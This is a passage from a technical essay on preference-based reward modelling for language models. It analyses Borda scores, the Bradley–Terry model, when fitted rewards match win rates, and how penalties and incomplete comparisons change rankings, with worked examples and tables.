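The uniform distribution also simplifies training when the reference policy supplies the opponents, so that μ = π_ref. The best policy under the usual KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(B_μ(y)/τ), and its normalizing constant is normally hard to compute. When the percentiles are uniform, the constant is 1/(τ(e^(1/τ) − 1)) for every prompt. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses this constant in the simplest case of its method, with percentiles estimated from a stored bank of reference rewards. The formula doesn't extend to several judges who disagree, because the average of their percentiles is generally not uniform.

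Both of these training methods count ties as full wins. This doesn't affect the ranking when there is one judge, but it can when there are several. Suppose μ gives equal weight to five responses, including y and z. One judge puts z first and ties the other four. A second judge ranks all five without ties, with y first and z third. If ties count as half a win, z has the higher average win rate, 0.70 to 0.65. If they count as full wins, y leads by 0.90 to 0.80, because it gains more from the first judge's four-way tie.

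### Judges and responses on a line

Now let each response be a number between 0 and 1, for example how formal an answer is. Each judge has an ideal point and prefers whichever response is nearer to it, and the ideal points are uniformly distributed. If y is below z, the judges who prefer y are those with ideal points below the midpoint, so

P(y≻z) = (y + z)/2 for y < z, and P(y≻z) = 1 − (y + z)/2 for y > z.

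The response nearer to 1/2 always wins a majority, so 1/2 is the Condorcet winner. If y < z, P(y≻z) exceeds 1/2 exactly when y + z > 1, which means y is closer to 1/2.

If μ is uniform, the score has one part for the opponents below y and one for those above:

B_μ(y) = ∫₀^y (1 − (y + z)/2) dz + ∫_y^1 ((y + z)/2) dz.

The parts are y − (3/4)y² and 1/4 + y/2 − (3/4)y², which add up to

B_μ(y) = 1/4 + (3/2) y(1 − y).

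This equals 5/8 − (3/2)(y − 1/2)², a decreasing function of the distance from y to 1/2. The score reproduces the whole majority ordering, with a maximum of 0.625 at 1/2. Averaging the judges' percentiles gives the same maximum. Judges whose ideal points lie between 0.25 and 0.75 put the response 1/2 at the 75th percentile on average, and the others put it at exactly the 50th.

Now give μ the density 2z, so that opponents are more common near 1. The two parts become y² − (5/6)y³ and 1/3 + y/2 − (5/6)y³, and the score is

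B_μ(y) = 1/3 + y/2 + y² − (5/3)y³.

Its slope, 1/2 + 2y − 5y², is zero at y = (2 + √14)/10, or about 0.574. The judges and their preferences have not changed, but the highest score has moved away from the Condorcet winner:

| Response | Score, μ uniform | Score, μ with density 2z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| 0.25 | 0.531 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 0.574 | 0.617 | 0.635 |
| 0.75 | 0.531 | 0.568 |
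| 1 | 0.250 | 0.167 |

In a direct comparison, 53.7% of judges prefer 0.5 to 0.574. Every response between 0.5 and about 0.644 has a higher score than the response 0.5 but loses to it in a majority vote.

To see why the peak moves, write F(y) for the share of opponents below y and f for the density of μ. For any continuous density, the slope of the score is

(1 − 2y) f(y) + 1/2 − F(y).

When y moves slightly to the right, it wins some judges from every opponent on its right and loses as many to every opponent on its left. This contributes 1/2 − F(y) to the slope of its score. The other term comes from the opponents that y overtakes, against whom it exchanges the judges on its left for those on its right. At y = 1/2 those two groups are equal and the term vanishes, so the slope there is 1/2 − F(1/2). With density 2z, only a quarter of the opponents lie below 1/2, so moving right raises the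 score. The response with the highest score always lies between 1/2 and the median of μ, which is 0.707 here. The uniform μ agrees with the majorities in this example because it is symmetric about the judges' middle point, but in general a convenient choice of μ is not enough to ensure agreement.

The density 2z also came from treating the area of a square as uniform. If the responses are squares and the judges care about side length, an analyst who treats the side as uniform recommends a side of 0.5 metres, while one who treats the area as uniform recommends 0.574 metres. González and colleagues call the point with the highest soft-Copeland score the "Condorcet winner". In their model, where a single hidden function governs every comparison, that point is also the Condorcet winner in the usual sense, but on this line the two can differ.

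### When is there a best response?

A finite list of responses always contains one with the highest score, but an infinite set may not. In the experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the exact score rises towards 0.9 as the response a approaches 0.8 from below, then drops to 0.45 at 0.8 itself. Responses of 0.79 and 0.799 score 0.89 and 0.899, and a response closer to 0.8 but still below it always scores higher.

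The score B_μ reaches its maximum if the response space is compact and P(y≻z) is continuous in y for every opponent z. A region of ordinary space is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary. To see why these conditions suffice, take responses y₁, y₂, … that approach y. By continuity, P(yₙ≻z) approaches P(y≻z) for each z. Since these probabilities never exceed 1, their averages over μ also converge by the dominated convergence theorem, so B_μ(yₙ) approaches B_μ(y). The score is therefore continuous, and a continuous function on a compact space reaches its maximum.

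The line example doesn't quite satisfy the second condition, because P(y≻z) jumps from z to 1 − z as y passes an opponent z from left to right. But for any given y, the jump occurs only at the opponent z = y, which has probability zero under a continuous μ. The theorem allows exceptions of probability zero, so a best response exists for both of the distributions above.

A highest-scoring response may not exist if μ puts positive probability on a single point. Suppose judges are uniformly distributed on [0, 1] and prefer the closer response, and the opponent is always at 0.6. A response slightly to the left of 0.6 wins nearly every judge on that side, so its score is just under 0.6 and rises as it moves closer to the opponent. At 0.6 itself, the response ties with the opponent and its score drops to 1/2. No response achieves a score of exactly 0.6, so there is no maximum, even though the response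 space is compact.

Without compactness, there can be no best response even when the responses are texts. Suppose every judge prefers the longer of two texts, and μ returns a text of n tokens with probability 1/2ⁿ. A text of n tokens then scores 1 − 3/2ⁿ⁺¹, which is 0.25 for one token, 0.625 for two and 0.8125 for three. The scores approach 1 but never reach it. A limit on length would restore a best response, but any text of the maximum length would qualify.

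When no best response exists, no mixture of responses attains the supremum of B_μ either, though some responses come arbitrarily close. The penalised objective still has an optimal policy in this case. Because B_μ lies between 0 and 1, the factor exp(B_μ(y)/τ) lies between 1 and e^(1/τ), so multiplying π_ref by this factor and normalising always gives a proper distribution, which is the optimal policy.

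## If the Bradley–Terry model is true, does the score rank responses as the reward does?

If the Bradley–Terry model is true, the score ranks responses as the reward does for every sampling distribution. In the ten-judge example, the top-scoring response changes from A to B once C makes up more than a quarter of the opponents. This can't happen under a true Bradley–Terry model, because the response with the higher reward is more likely to win against any given opponent. However, the score isn't proportional to the reward, so the two can still rank policies differently when those policies return a mixture of good and bad responses.

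### The proof

Putting the model into the definition of the score gives

B_μ(y) = ∫ σ(r(y) − r(z)) μ(dz).

Suppose r(y) is greater than r(y′). Because σ is strictly increasing, σ(r(y) − r(z)) is greater than σ(r(y′) − r(z)) for every opponent z. Averaging over opponents preserves this strict inequality, so B_μ(y) is greater than B_μ(y′). If the two rewards are equal, the two responses have equal win probabilities against every opponent and therefore the same score. The score and the reward thus give the same ranking, including ties.

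The argument works for finite and infinite sets of responses, and for responses that μ never produces. Both responses must be scored against the same μ. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) gives the same result for a uniformly drawn opponent, but notes that the rankings may differ when some pairs are never compared, even if the Bradley–Terry model is true.

Zhang and Ranganath consider every training objective that averages h(q), where q is the probability that one response is preferred to another and h is a strictly increasing function. If h is the identity, the objective is the win rate. If h is the log-odds function, log(q/(1 − q)), the objective is the average reward minus a constant, because the log-odds of σ(r(y) − r(z)) are r(y) − r(z). They prove that under the Bradley–Terry model with finite rewards, all these objectives have the same optimal policies,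 namely those that return only the highest-reward responses to each prompt (Proposition 4.1). These policies also have the highest possible win rate against every μ.

The proposition assumes that the developers can choose such a policy. It also leaves out the penalty for drifting from a reference policy. Without these two simplifications, the objectives can have different optima.

### Other link functions

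The proof uses only one property of σ, which is that it is strictly increasing. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, make the same argument for any model of the form

P(y≻z) = F(r(y) − r(z)),

where F is a strictly increasing function called the link. They take the opponent to be uniformly distributed, but the argument works for any μ. They add that the result doesn't even need a link function, as long as the higher-ranked response in each pair does at least as well against every opponent.

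The best-known alternative to the Bradley–Terry model is Thurstone's, in which F is the normal cumulative distribution function (*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, 2020). With rewards 0, 1 and 3 and a uniform opponent, the scores are 0.220, 0.455 and 0.825 under Thurstone's model, and 0.272, 0.450 and 0.778 under the Bradley–Terry model.

Both models describe a judge who perceives each response's value with some random error and picks the one that seems better. The judge picks y over z when z's error minus y's error is less than y's true value minus z's. If the errors are independent and come from the same distribution, the link is the cumulative distribution function of the difference between two errors. Normal errors produce Thurstone's model, and Gumbel errors, whose distribution is bell-shaped but skewed, produce the Bradley–Terry model.

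*Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data* (Nguyen, 2022) extends the result to judges who pick one item from a menu of any fixed size. Nguyen uses "generalized Borda score" differently, for the probability that a judge picks an item from a random menu containing it. With menus of two, this is the win rate against a uniformly drawn rival. Nguyen proves that the score ranks items by their true values for every menu size, a property called "Borda consistency", whenever the errors are independent, share one distribution, and have a continuous density over the whole real line. This holds because judges pick the better of two items more often when a menu contains both, and when a menu contains only one of them, the better item is more likely to be picked than the worse one would be in its place.

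If the errors have a limited range, F can reach 1, and responses with different rewards may get the same score. For example, if each error lies between −0.5 and 0.5, responses with rewards 1 and 3 both always beat an opponent with reward 0, so they tie if every opponent has reward 0. The score never reverses their order, and including either of them among the opponents breaks the tie.

The order can reverse when the errors have different distributions, because the win rate measures how often a policy does better and ignores the margin. *AnyRank* (2026), a study of how to rank policies, gives an example in which each task has ten subgoals. One policy completes all ten with probability 0.7 and none otherwise, so its average result is 0.7. A second policy averages 0.85, but the first beats both it and a third, weaker policy about 70% of the time. The first policy's win rate against the other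 two is about 0.7, while the second's is at most 0.65, even if it always beats the third.

### The order is the same but the spacing is not

Even under a true Bradley–Terry model, differences in score are not proportional to differences in reward. Take three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 3:

| Opponent | Score of reward 0 | Score of reward 1 | Score of reward 3 | Lower gap | Upper gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
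| Uniform over the three | 0.272 | 0.450 | 0.778 | 0.178 | 0.328 |
| Always reward 0 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.953 | 0.231 | 0.222 |
| Always reward 3 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.072 | 0.381 |

The upper gap in reward is twice the lower one. When the opponent is drawn uniformly, the upper gap in score is 1.8 times the lower one. When the opponent always has reward 0, the lower gap in score is slightly larger than the upper one.

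As the reward of a response y increases, its score rises at a rate equal to the average of P(y≻z)(1 − P(y≻z)) over the opponents z. This product is largest, at 1/4, when the two responses are evenly matched, and close to zero when the result is nearly certain. An opponent with reward 0 therefore separates responses with rewards near 0 better than those with much higher rewards.

The opponent's reward affects how many comparisons a ranking requires. Suppose two responses have rewards 5 and 6, and researchers want the difference between their win fractions to be about twice its standard error. Against an opponent with reward 0, the responses win 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, and each needs about 2,050 comparisons. Against an opponent with reward 5.5, they win 38% and 62% of the time, and each needs about 31. Both opponents give the same ranking in the long run.

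Converting the scores to log-odds doesn't usually restore the spacing. With the uniform opponent, the log-odds of the three scores differ by 0.78 and 1.45, while the rewards differ by 1 and 2. Restoring the spacing requires converting each win probability to log-odds before averaging, since the average of the log-odds is r(y) minus the opponents' average reward. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that the log-odds of the average win probability are at least r(y) − C, where C is the logarithm of the average of e^(r(z)) over the opponents. The bound is exact if every opponent has the same reward, and the log-odds of the scores then equal the rewards up to a constant.

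### Policies that mix good and bad responses

A policy's win rate is the average score of its responses, so the spacing between scores matters when a policy returns more than one response. Suppose the opponent's response always has reward 0. One policy always returns a response with reward 1, and a second returns responses with rewards 3 and 0 equally often. The second policy has a higher expected reward, 1.5 against 1, but its win rate is (0.953 + 0.5)/2 = 0.726, slightly below the first policy's 0.731.

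The result depends on the opponent. If the opponent always has reward 3, the steady policy wins 11.9% of the time and the even mixture wins 27.4%. A policy that returns reward 3 just 30% of the time, and reward 0 otherwise, wins 18.3%, although its expected reward is only 0.9. As a function of the policy's reward, the win rate is concave above the opponent's reward and convex below it. For a given expected reward, variation therefore lowers the win rate of a policy that is ahead of its opponent and raises it for one that is behind.

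None of this contradicts Proposition 4.1. A developer who can always return the response with reward 3 should do so under either criterion. The criteria can disagree when the developer can't guarantee that response, for example because an action has an uncertain outcome. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) study decisions over many steps, where the environment limits what a policy can achieve. They point out that even under the Bradley–Terry model, the best policy by preference probability need not have the highest expected reward.

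For example, one action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives a reward of 3 with probability 0.35 and 0 otherwise. The second action has the higher expected reward, 1.05, but the first wins 51.7% of direct comparisons. Colaço Carr and colleagues also show that their criterion selects the same policies as average reward if each comparison counts as the difference in reward, r(y) − r(z), instead of the probability of winning.

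The two criteria agree if, for each level of reward, the same policy is at least as likely as the other to exceed it. They also agree if only two levels of reward are possible, such as right and wrong, because both the win rate and the expected reward then depend only on how often the policy reaches the higher level.

The choice of criterion has affected conclusions about Best-of-N, which generates N responses from a language model and returns the one with the highest learned reward. According to Sriraman and Block, Huang and colleagues judged policies by expected reward, found Best-of-N suboptimal, and proposed a more complicated version. Sriraman and Block judge policies by win rate instead, and prove that Best-of-N is optimal for a well-chosen N and that the more complicated version can do much worse. Their judge always prefers the response with the higher true reward, so it doesn't follow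 the Bradley–Terry model. They also make different assumptions about the error in the learned reward, so their result doesn't formally contradict the earlier one.

### Averaging over prompts

A policy's results on different prompts also form a mixture. Suppose two prompts are equally common and the opponent's response has reward 0 on both. A policy with reward 3 on one prompt and 0 on the other has an average reward of 1.5 and a win rate of 0.726. A policy with reward 1 on both has an average reward of 1 and a win rate of 0.731. These are the same numbers as before, though neither policy is random. The score and the reward rank responses to the same prompt identically, but they weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another differently.

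Rewards on different prompts don't share a natural zero. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) notes that adding any amount C(x) to the rewards of all responses to prompt x leaves the Bradley–Terry model unchanged. If two policies answer the same prompts, this shift raises their average rewards equally, so the comparison between them doesn't change. But the shift does affect any nonlinear function of the raw reward. The paper therefore chooses a reference response for each prompt, subtracts its reward, and takes log σ of the difference. Under the model, this is the log probability of beating the reference response. It rises quickly for poor responses and levels off for good ones, so training gains little from making a good response even better.

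The reward's lack of a fixed zero doesn't affect win rates, because they depend only on differences in reward within a prompt. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) uses this property to decide when generating another response is worth the delay. It converts each reward to its percentile among the language model's responses to the same prompt. This puts the rewards for all prompts on the same scale from 0 to 1, so the same penalty for delay can apply to every prompt.

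However, responses with equal scores on a common scale may not be equally valuable. Suppose one prompt has three possible responses with rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and another has three with rewards of 0, 1 and 3. With ties counted as half, the best response is at percentile 83 in both cases. Its Bradley–Terry score against an opponent drawn uniformly from the same three responses is 0.54 on the first prompt and 0.78 on the second, so the score reflects the larger differences on the second prompt, though not in proportion. For rewards that already have the same meaning on every prompt, such as the accuracy of a mathematical answer, *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* recommends using the original reward to maximise average accuracy.

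### The best policy under a penalty

The usual penalty for drifting from a reference policy π_ref also makes the spacing matter. Let g be the quantity to maximise and τ the weight of the penalty. Define π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/τ)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

Σ_y π(y) g(y) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) = τ log Z − τ KL(π ‖ π*).

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π* is the best policy. If g is the score, π* is proportional to π_ref exp(B_μ/τ), as in the earlier formula. If g is the reward and the penalty weight is β, π* is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the first formula as a training target, with the reference policy as the opponent.

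Under a true Bradley–Terry model, both policies favour responses in the same order relative to the reference, but by different amounts. When all the rewards are close together, σ(t) is approximately 1/2 + t/4. The score is then about a quarter of the reward plus a constant, and τ = β/4 gives nearly the same policy. When the rewards are further apart, the policies differ. The table uses β = 1, τ = 0.25 and a reference policy that returns three responses equally often:

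| Objective | Probabilities for rewards 0, 1, 3 | Probabilities for rewards 0, 1, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 4.2%, 11.4%, 84.4% | 0.005%, 0.012%, 99.98% |
| Win rate, uniform opponent | 9.4%, 19.2%, 71.3% | 7.7%, 14.4%, 77.9% |
| Win rate, opponent always reward 0 | 10.4%, 26.2%, 63.5% | 9.2%, 23.1%, 67.7% |

Raising the top reward from 3 to 10 almost eliminates the other two responses under the first objective, but has little effect under the second and third. Rewards can differ by any amount, whereas two scores can't differ by more than 1. Maximising the win rate can therefore multiply the odds of one response against another by at most e^(1/τ), or about 55 when τ = 0.25.

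Azar and colleagues criticise the log-odds objective because a small increase in a preference probability near 1 can count as much as a large increase near 0.5. For example, raising the probability from 0.98 to 0.99 adds about as much to the log-odds as raising it from 0.50 to 0.67.

They also point out that this can cause problems when data are scarce, even if the model is true. Suppose y beats z with probability 0.8. In three comparisons, y wins all three with probability 0.51, and the data look as if the judges always preferred y. Maximising the log-odds would therefore rule out z, whereas against an even mix of y and z, y's score rises only from 0.65 to 0.75 and z's falls only from 0.35 to 0.25. Azar and colleagues add that developers who fit a separate reward model partly avoid the problem, because in practice the fitted rewards stay finite.

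These differences between the optimal policies may not matter much in practice. Zhang and Ranganath trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on two datasets, using the identity, the logarithm and the log-odds as h. None of the three was consistently best. On one dataset, with preferences estimated by a Bradley–Terry reward, the highest win rate across four penalty weights was 69.9% for the identity and 70.5% for the log-odds. How well a training run minimised its own loss predicted its final win rate better than the choice of h did.

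## Does a fitted Bradley–Terry reward follow the score when the model is false?

Even when the judges' preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted reward ranks responses exactly by their generalized Borda score if both responses in every comparison are independent draws from μ, the reward can take any value for any response, and a finite best fit exists. Developers often depart from these conditions, for example by comparing only some pairs or penalising large rewards, and the two rankings can then differ.

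The model is usually false for a group of judges, even if it is true for each judge separately. Suppose half the judges give y a reward 3 higher than z's, and the other half give it a reward 1 lower. The first half choose y 95% of the time and the second half 27%, so y wins 61% of all comparisons. The fitted reward gap is therefore 0.45, although the average gap is 1. A single gap can always reproduce the win probability between two responses, but with three or more responses, generally no single set of rewards reproduces all the win probabilities from a mixture of judges. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee any bound on its error in estimating the judges' average reward, even with unlimited data from just two judges who each follow the Bradley–Terry model.

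### The theorem and its proof

With unlimited data from independent draws, the fitted reward minimises

L(r) = −Σ_y Σ_z μ(y) μ(z) P(y≻z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

Each term is the loss from comparisons in which y beats z, weighted by how often they occur. To find the minimum, change the reward of one response y and hold the others fixed. Raising r(y) lowers the loss from a win over z at the rate 1 − σ(r(y) − r(z)), and increases the loss from a defeat by z at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)). Weighting these rates by the probabilities of winning and losing gives the derivative

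μ(y) Σ_z μ(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y≻z)].

At the minimum this is zero. If μ(y) is positive, it follows that

B_μ(y) = Σ_z μ(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is the response's actual win rate against μ, and the right side is the win rate the fitted model predicts. The two are equal for every response, although the predictions for individual pairs may be wrong.

Halpern and colleagues derive the ranking by writing the score as B_μ(y) = f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ_z μ(z) σ(t − r(z)). The function f is the same for every response and is strictly increasing because σ is, so the score and the fitted reward rank responses identically, including ties. If μ is continuous, integrals replace the sums, and the result holds for all responses outside a set of probability zero.

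Self-comparisons do not affect the fit, because they contribute 1/2 to both sides of the condition. This matters when μ is uneven. In the earlier example with weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for A, B and C, discarding the self-comparisons gave B a higher raw win fraction than A. The reward fitted to the same data is still 0.09 higher for A than for B, which matches the order of their scores.

A finite best fit exists unless the responses split into two groups such that every member of one always beats every member of the other. In that case, widening the gap between the groups always lowers the loss, so the gap grows without limit. If there is no such split, raising some rewards far enough above the rest increases the loss, because a response in the upper group sometimes loses to one in the lower group. Since the loss is convex, it then has a minimum, which is unique up to adding the same constant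 to every reward.

### What the fit does to individual match-ups

For the ten judges and a uniform μ, the fitted rewards are 0 for C, about 1.03 for A and about 1.17 for B. This is the order of the Borda scores, 0.333, 0.567 and 0.600. The individual predictions are all wrong by the same amount:

| Match-up | Judges' probability | Fitted probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.600 | 0.464 | −0.136 |
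| B beats C | 0.900 | 0.764 | −0.136 |
| C beats A | 0.400 | 0.264 | −0.136 |

The fit underrates A against B and overrates A against C by the same 0.136, so A's average is correct. The errors for B and C cancel in the same way.

*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) distinguishes how the loss behaves on a single pair from how it behaves on many. For a single pair, the best reward gap is the log-odds of the preference probability, so the reward always favours the majority's choice. If the reward were fitted only to the A–B comparisons, A would lead B by 0.41. Adding the comparisons with C puts B ahead of A, because one set of rewards has to fit all three pairs.

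Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far a set of preferences is from any Bradley–Terry model. Under such a model, the log-odds equal reward gaps, which add up to zero around any three responses because [r(x) − r(y)] + [r(y) − r(z)] + [r(z) − r(x)] = 0. The ten judges' log-odds are 0.41 for A over B, 2.20 for B over C and −0.41 for C over A, which add up to 2.20. Wills and colleagues square the sum for each triple and average over random triples drawn from μ to get a quantity they call triangle-curl, which is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. The ten judges' preferences violate the model even though their majorities contain no cycle.

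Triangle-curl also helps separate two sources of error. A reward model may be too simple to represent the best rewards, or there may be no rewards that reproduce the preferences. Wills and colleagues prove an upper bound on the excess loss with one term for each source. A large enough neural network can make the first term as small as desired, but it doesn't change the second.

When the Bradley–Terry model is false, the fit recovers the Bradley–Terry model closest to the actual preference probabilities in average KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. This is because the expected loss equals that average plus a constant, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*

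The researchers tested this on 16 artificial items with known rewards. In one version, the preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model. In the other, the researchers altered the preferences so that no rewards could reproduce them, but kept the closest Bradley–Terry model the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the fitted rewards approached those of this closest model in both versions. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the model was true, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when it was false, because even the closest Bradley–Terry model didn't match the altered preferences.

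Because the fitted reward follows the Borda score, judges can sometimes gain by lying, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Five of the ten judges rank the responses A, B, C. If two of them claim to prefer C to B, P(B≻C) falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and B's score falls from 0.600 to 0.533. A, their true favourite, keeps its score of 0.567 and now has the highest fitted reward.

### From chess ratings to language models

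The condition that actual and predicted win rates must agree is almost a century old. Ernst Zermelo devised the Bradley–Terry model in 1929 to rate chess players, according to *Systemic Testing on Bradley-Terry Model against Nonlinear Ranking Hierarchy*. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) also credits Zermelo with introducing it, and Bradley and Terry with formalising it in 1952.

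Halpern and colleagues trace the condition to Zermelo's paper. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Lester Ford in 1957. Henry Daniels restated it in 1969 and Thomas Jech in 1983. All of these writers assumed that the model had generated the results, and they used the condition to calculate the players' strengths by finding values that made each player's expected number of wins equal to the actual number. But the derivation doesn't use the assumption that the model is true.

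*Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) connected the condition with voting. Halpern and colleagues describe its statement as the closest to the modern theorem. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version for training language models, with uniformly drawn pairs and an optional penalty on large rewards. They noted similar results by Rajkumar and Agarwal from 2014. Halpern and colleagues' 2026 version allows unequal weights.

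Siththaranjan and colleagues also explain why the theorem involves Borda's equal steps between places rather than another scale of points. Suppose two judges rank three responses X, Y, Z and Z, Y, X, and two others rank them Y, X, Z and Z, X, Y. Every match-up is a draw in both cases, so pairwise data can't distinguish them. A scale of 3, 1 and 0 points puts X above Y in the first case, by 3 to 2, and Y above X in the second. With Borda's 2, 1 and 0 points, X and Y tie in both. The researchers prove that only scales with equal steps give rankings that depend on the pairwise proportions alone.

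### Judges who differ for hidden reasons

The same researchers' simulation with responses between 0 and 1 tests the theorem where the model is clearly false. The hidden variable determines whether a judge places a high value or no value on responses of at least 0.8. As calculated earlier, response a scores a + 0.1 against a uniform opponent if a is below 0.8, and 0.05 + a/2 otherwise.

The fitted reward should therefore rise until just before 0.8, then drop to its value at response 0.35. From there it should rise more slowly, reaching its value at response 0.45 at the upper end. The reward fitted to simulated comparisons closely matched this pattern, whereas average utility rises throughout. If the fit follows the score exactly, it ranks 16% of randomly drawn pairs in the opposite order to average utility.

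In all of these reversed pairs, one response is below 0.8 and the other is at or above it. The judges split evenly on such pairs because the hidden variable decides which response they prefer. The fit still separates many of them widely. For example, response 0.79 has a score of 0.89, while response 1 has a score of 0.55. The difference comes entirely from their results against other opponents.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for effects of a hidden variable in real language model data. They used a dataset in which some labels identify the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The prompts in the two parts were so different that a reward model could infer which criterion applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion. They then tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful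 answers. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of cases, one trained only on the harmlessness labels in 3.7%, and one trained on both in 25.1%.

This result fits the theorem but is weak evidence for it, because many ways of combining the two criteria would give a figure between the extremes. The simulation is a stricter test because the theorem predicts the entire ranking.

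### When only some pairs are compared

The theorem relies on both responses coming from the same distribution. In general, let w(y, z) be the frequency with which the data include the pair y and z. The condition for the best fit becomes

Σ_z w(y, z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y≻z)] = 0.

The fitted model still reproduces each response's total number of wins in the data. But each response may have its own mix of opponents, so the function f may differ between responses, and the proof fails.

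An extreme example has four responses and only three compared pairs: A with C, C with D, and B with D. The table gives all the preference probabilities, including those for the pairs that nobody compared, and the scores against a uniform opponent:

| | A | B | C | D | Score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.325 | 2.60 |
| **B** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.750 | 0.85 |
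| **C** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.475 | 2.20 |
| **D** | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.450 | 0 |

The three compared pairs form a chain, so the fit adds up their log-odds. C beats D with probability 0.9, which puts C's reward 2.20 above D's. A beats C with probability 0.6, which puts A another 0.41 higher. B beats D with probability 0.7, which puts B 0.85 above D. The fitted model therefore predicts that A beats B 85% of the time, but A actually wins 10% of the time.

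B does better than A against every opponent, so B has the higher score for every choice of μ. The fit ranks A first, although A has the lowest score against a uniform opponent. If the researchers had compared all pairs equally often, the fit would have ranked B first and A last, by the theorem.

The data don't reveal the problem, because the fitted rewards reproduce all three observed probabilities exactly, as they would any other three probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. When a Bradley–Terry model can represent the true preferences, Pukdee and colleagues guarantee that the fit recovers them, but only for the pairs in the data. A batch of comparisons between A and B would reveal the problem.

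Incomplete comparisons are common. *Moment Estimation in Paired Comparison Models with a Growing Number of Subjects* gives sports leagues, crowdsourced evaluations and journal rankings as examples, and describes statistical models as a remedy for the unreliability of raw win counts. Such a model works well in the earlier example of four players, where the organisers mostly paired players of similar strength and Y had the best raw win fraction. A reward fitted to the same results ranks the players correctly, with W and X level at 2.77, Y at 1.39 and Z at 0. The players' results are close to a Bradley–Terry model, so the rewards predict the missing match-ups well, but in the four-response example the predictions are badly wrong.

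Smaller departures from independent sampling also matter. The theorem requires w(y, z) to be proportional to μ(y)μ(z) for different responses y and z. Drawing both responses from μ and discarding identical pairs satisfies this requirement, but drawing the first from μ and the second from the rest does not, unless μ gives every response the same weight.

Some datasets have no judges at all. A developer might take every preferred response from a strong model and every rejected response from a weak one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the two draws are independent for each prompt, the resulting labels always fit a Bradley–Terry model, with the reward

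r(y) = log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the strong and weak models return y. If the strong model returns a response 50% of the time and the weak model 20%, its reward is 0.92, whatever people would think of it. The fitted reward then follows a Borda score, but for preferences that the construction of the dataset created. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may fail if the developer instead makes each preferred response by editing the rejected one, since the two are then far from independent.

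### Penalties on large rewards

Developers often add a penalty to keep rewards finite and stable. A common theoretical version adds (λ/2) Σ_y r(y)² to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The condition for the best fit becomes

B_μ(y) = Σ_z μ(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) + λr(y)/μ(y).

If μ is uniform, the last term is the same increasing function of the reward for every response, so the ranking still follows the score. If μ is not uniform, the penalty shrinks the rewards of rare responses towards zero more than those of common ones, because fewer comparisons counteract it.

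This can reverse the order of two responses. Take the ten judges and weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for A, B and C:

| Response | Score | Reward, no penalty | Reward, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.21 | −1.25 | −0.93 |

The unpenalised rewards in the table are shifted to sum to zero, which the penalised rewards do automatically. A has the highest score but is the rarest response, and even this small penalty moves its reward below B's.

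Weighting the penalty by μ solves the problem. With (λ/2) Σ_y μ(y) r(y)², the last term in the condition becomes λr(y). The ranking then follows the score for every positive λ, and a finite best fit always exists. Procaccia and colleagues' method for discounting near-copies uses this kind of weighted penalty. Developers often penalise the neural network's parameters instead of the rewards, and neither version of the condition covers that case.

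### Rewards that depend on shared features

The proof changes the reward of one response while holding the others fixed. A real reward model usually can't do this, because the same parameters determine the rewards of all responses.

Suppose the reward is a constant θ times a response's length in thousands of words, and three responses have 100, 1,000 and 1,100 words. Nine judges in ten rank the 1,000-word response first, the 1,100-word response second and the 100-word response last. The tenth always prefers the shorter response. If all pairs are equally common, the best fit is θ ≈ 2.0, which gives rewards of 0.2, 2.0 and 2.2. The longest response has the highest reward, although every judge prefers the 1,000-word response to it.

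This couldn't happen with an unrestricted reward, because the 1,000-word response scores 0.80 and the longest one scores 0.47. More generally, if all judges have consistent rankings and all prefer y to z, then y beats every opponent at least as often as z does, and its score is higher. The restricted model has only one parameter, so its best fit satisfies only one condition, an average over all the responses. In most of the data the longer response wins, and the small difference between 1,000 and 1,100 words has little influence on θ.

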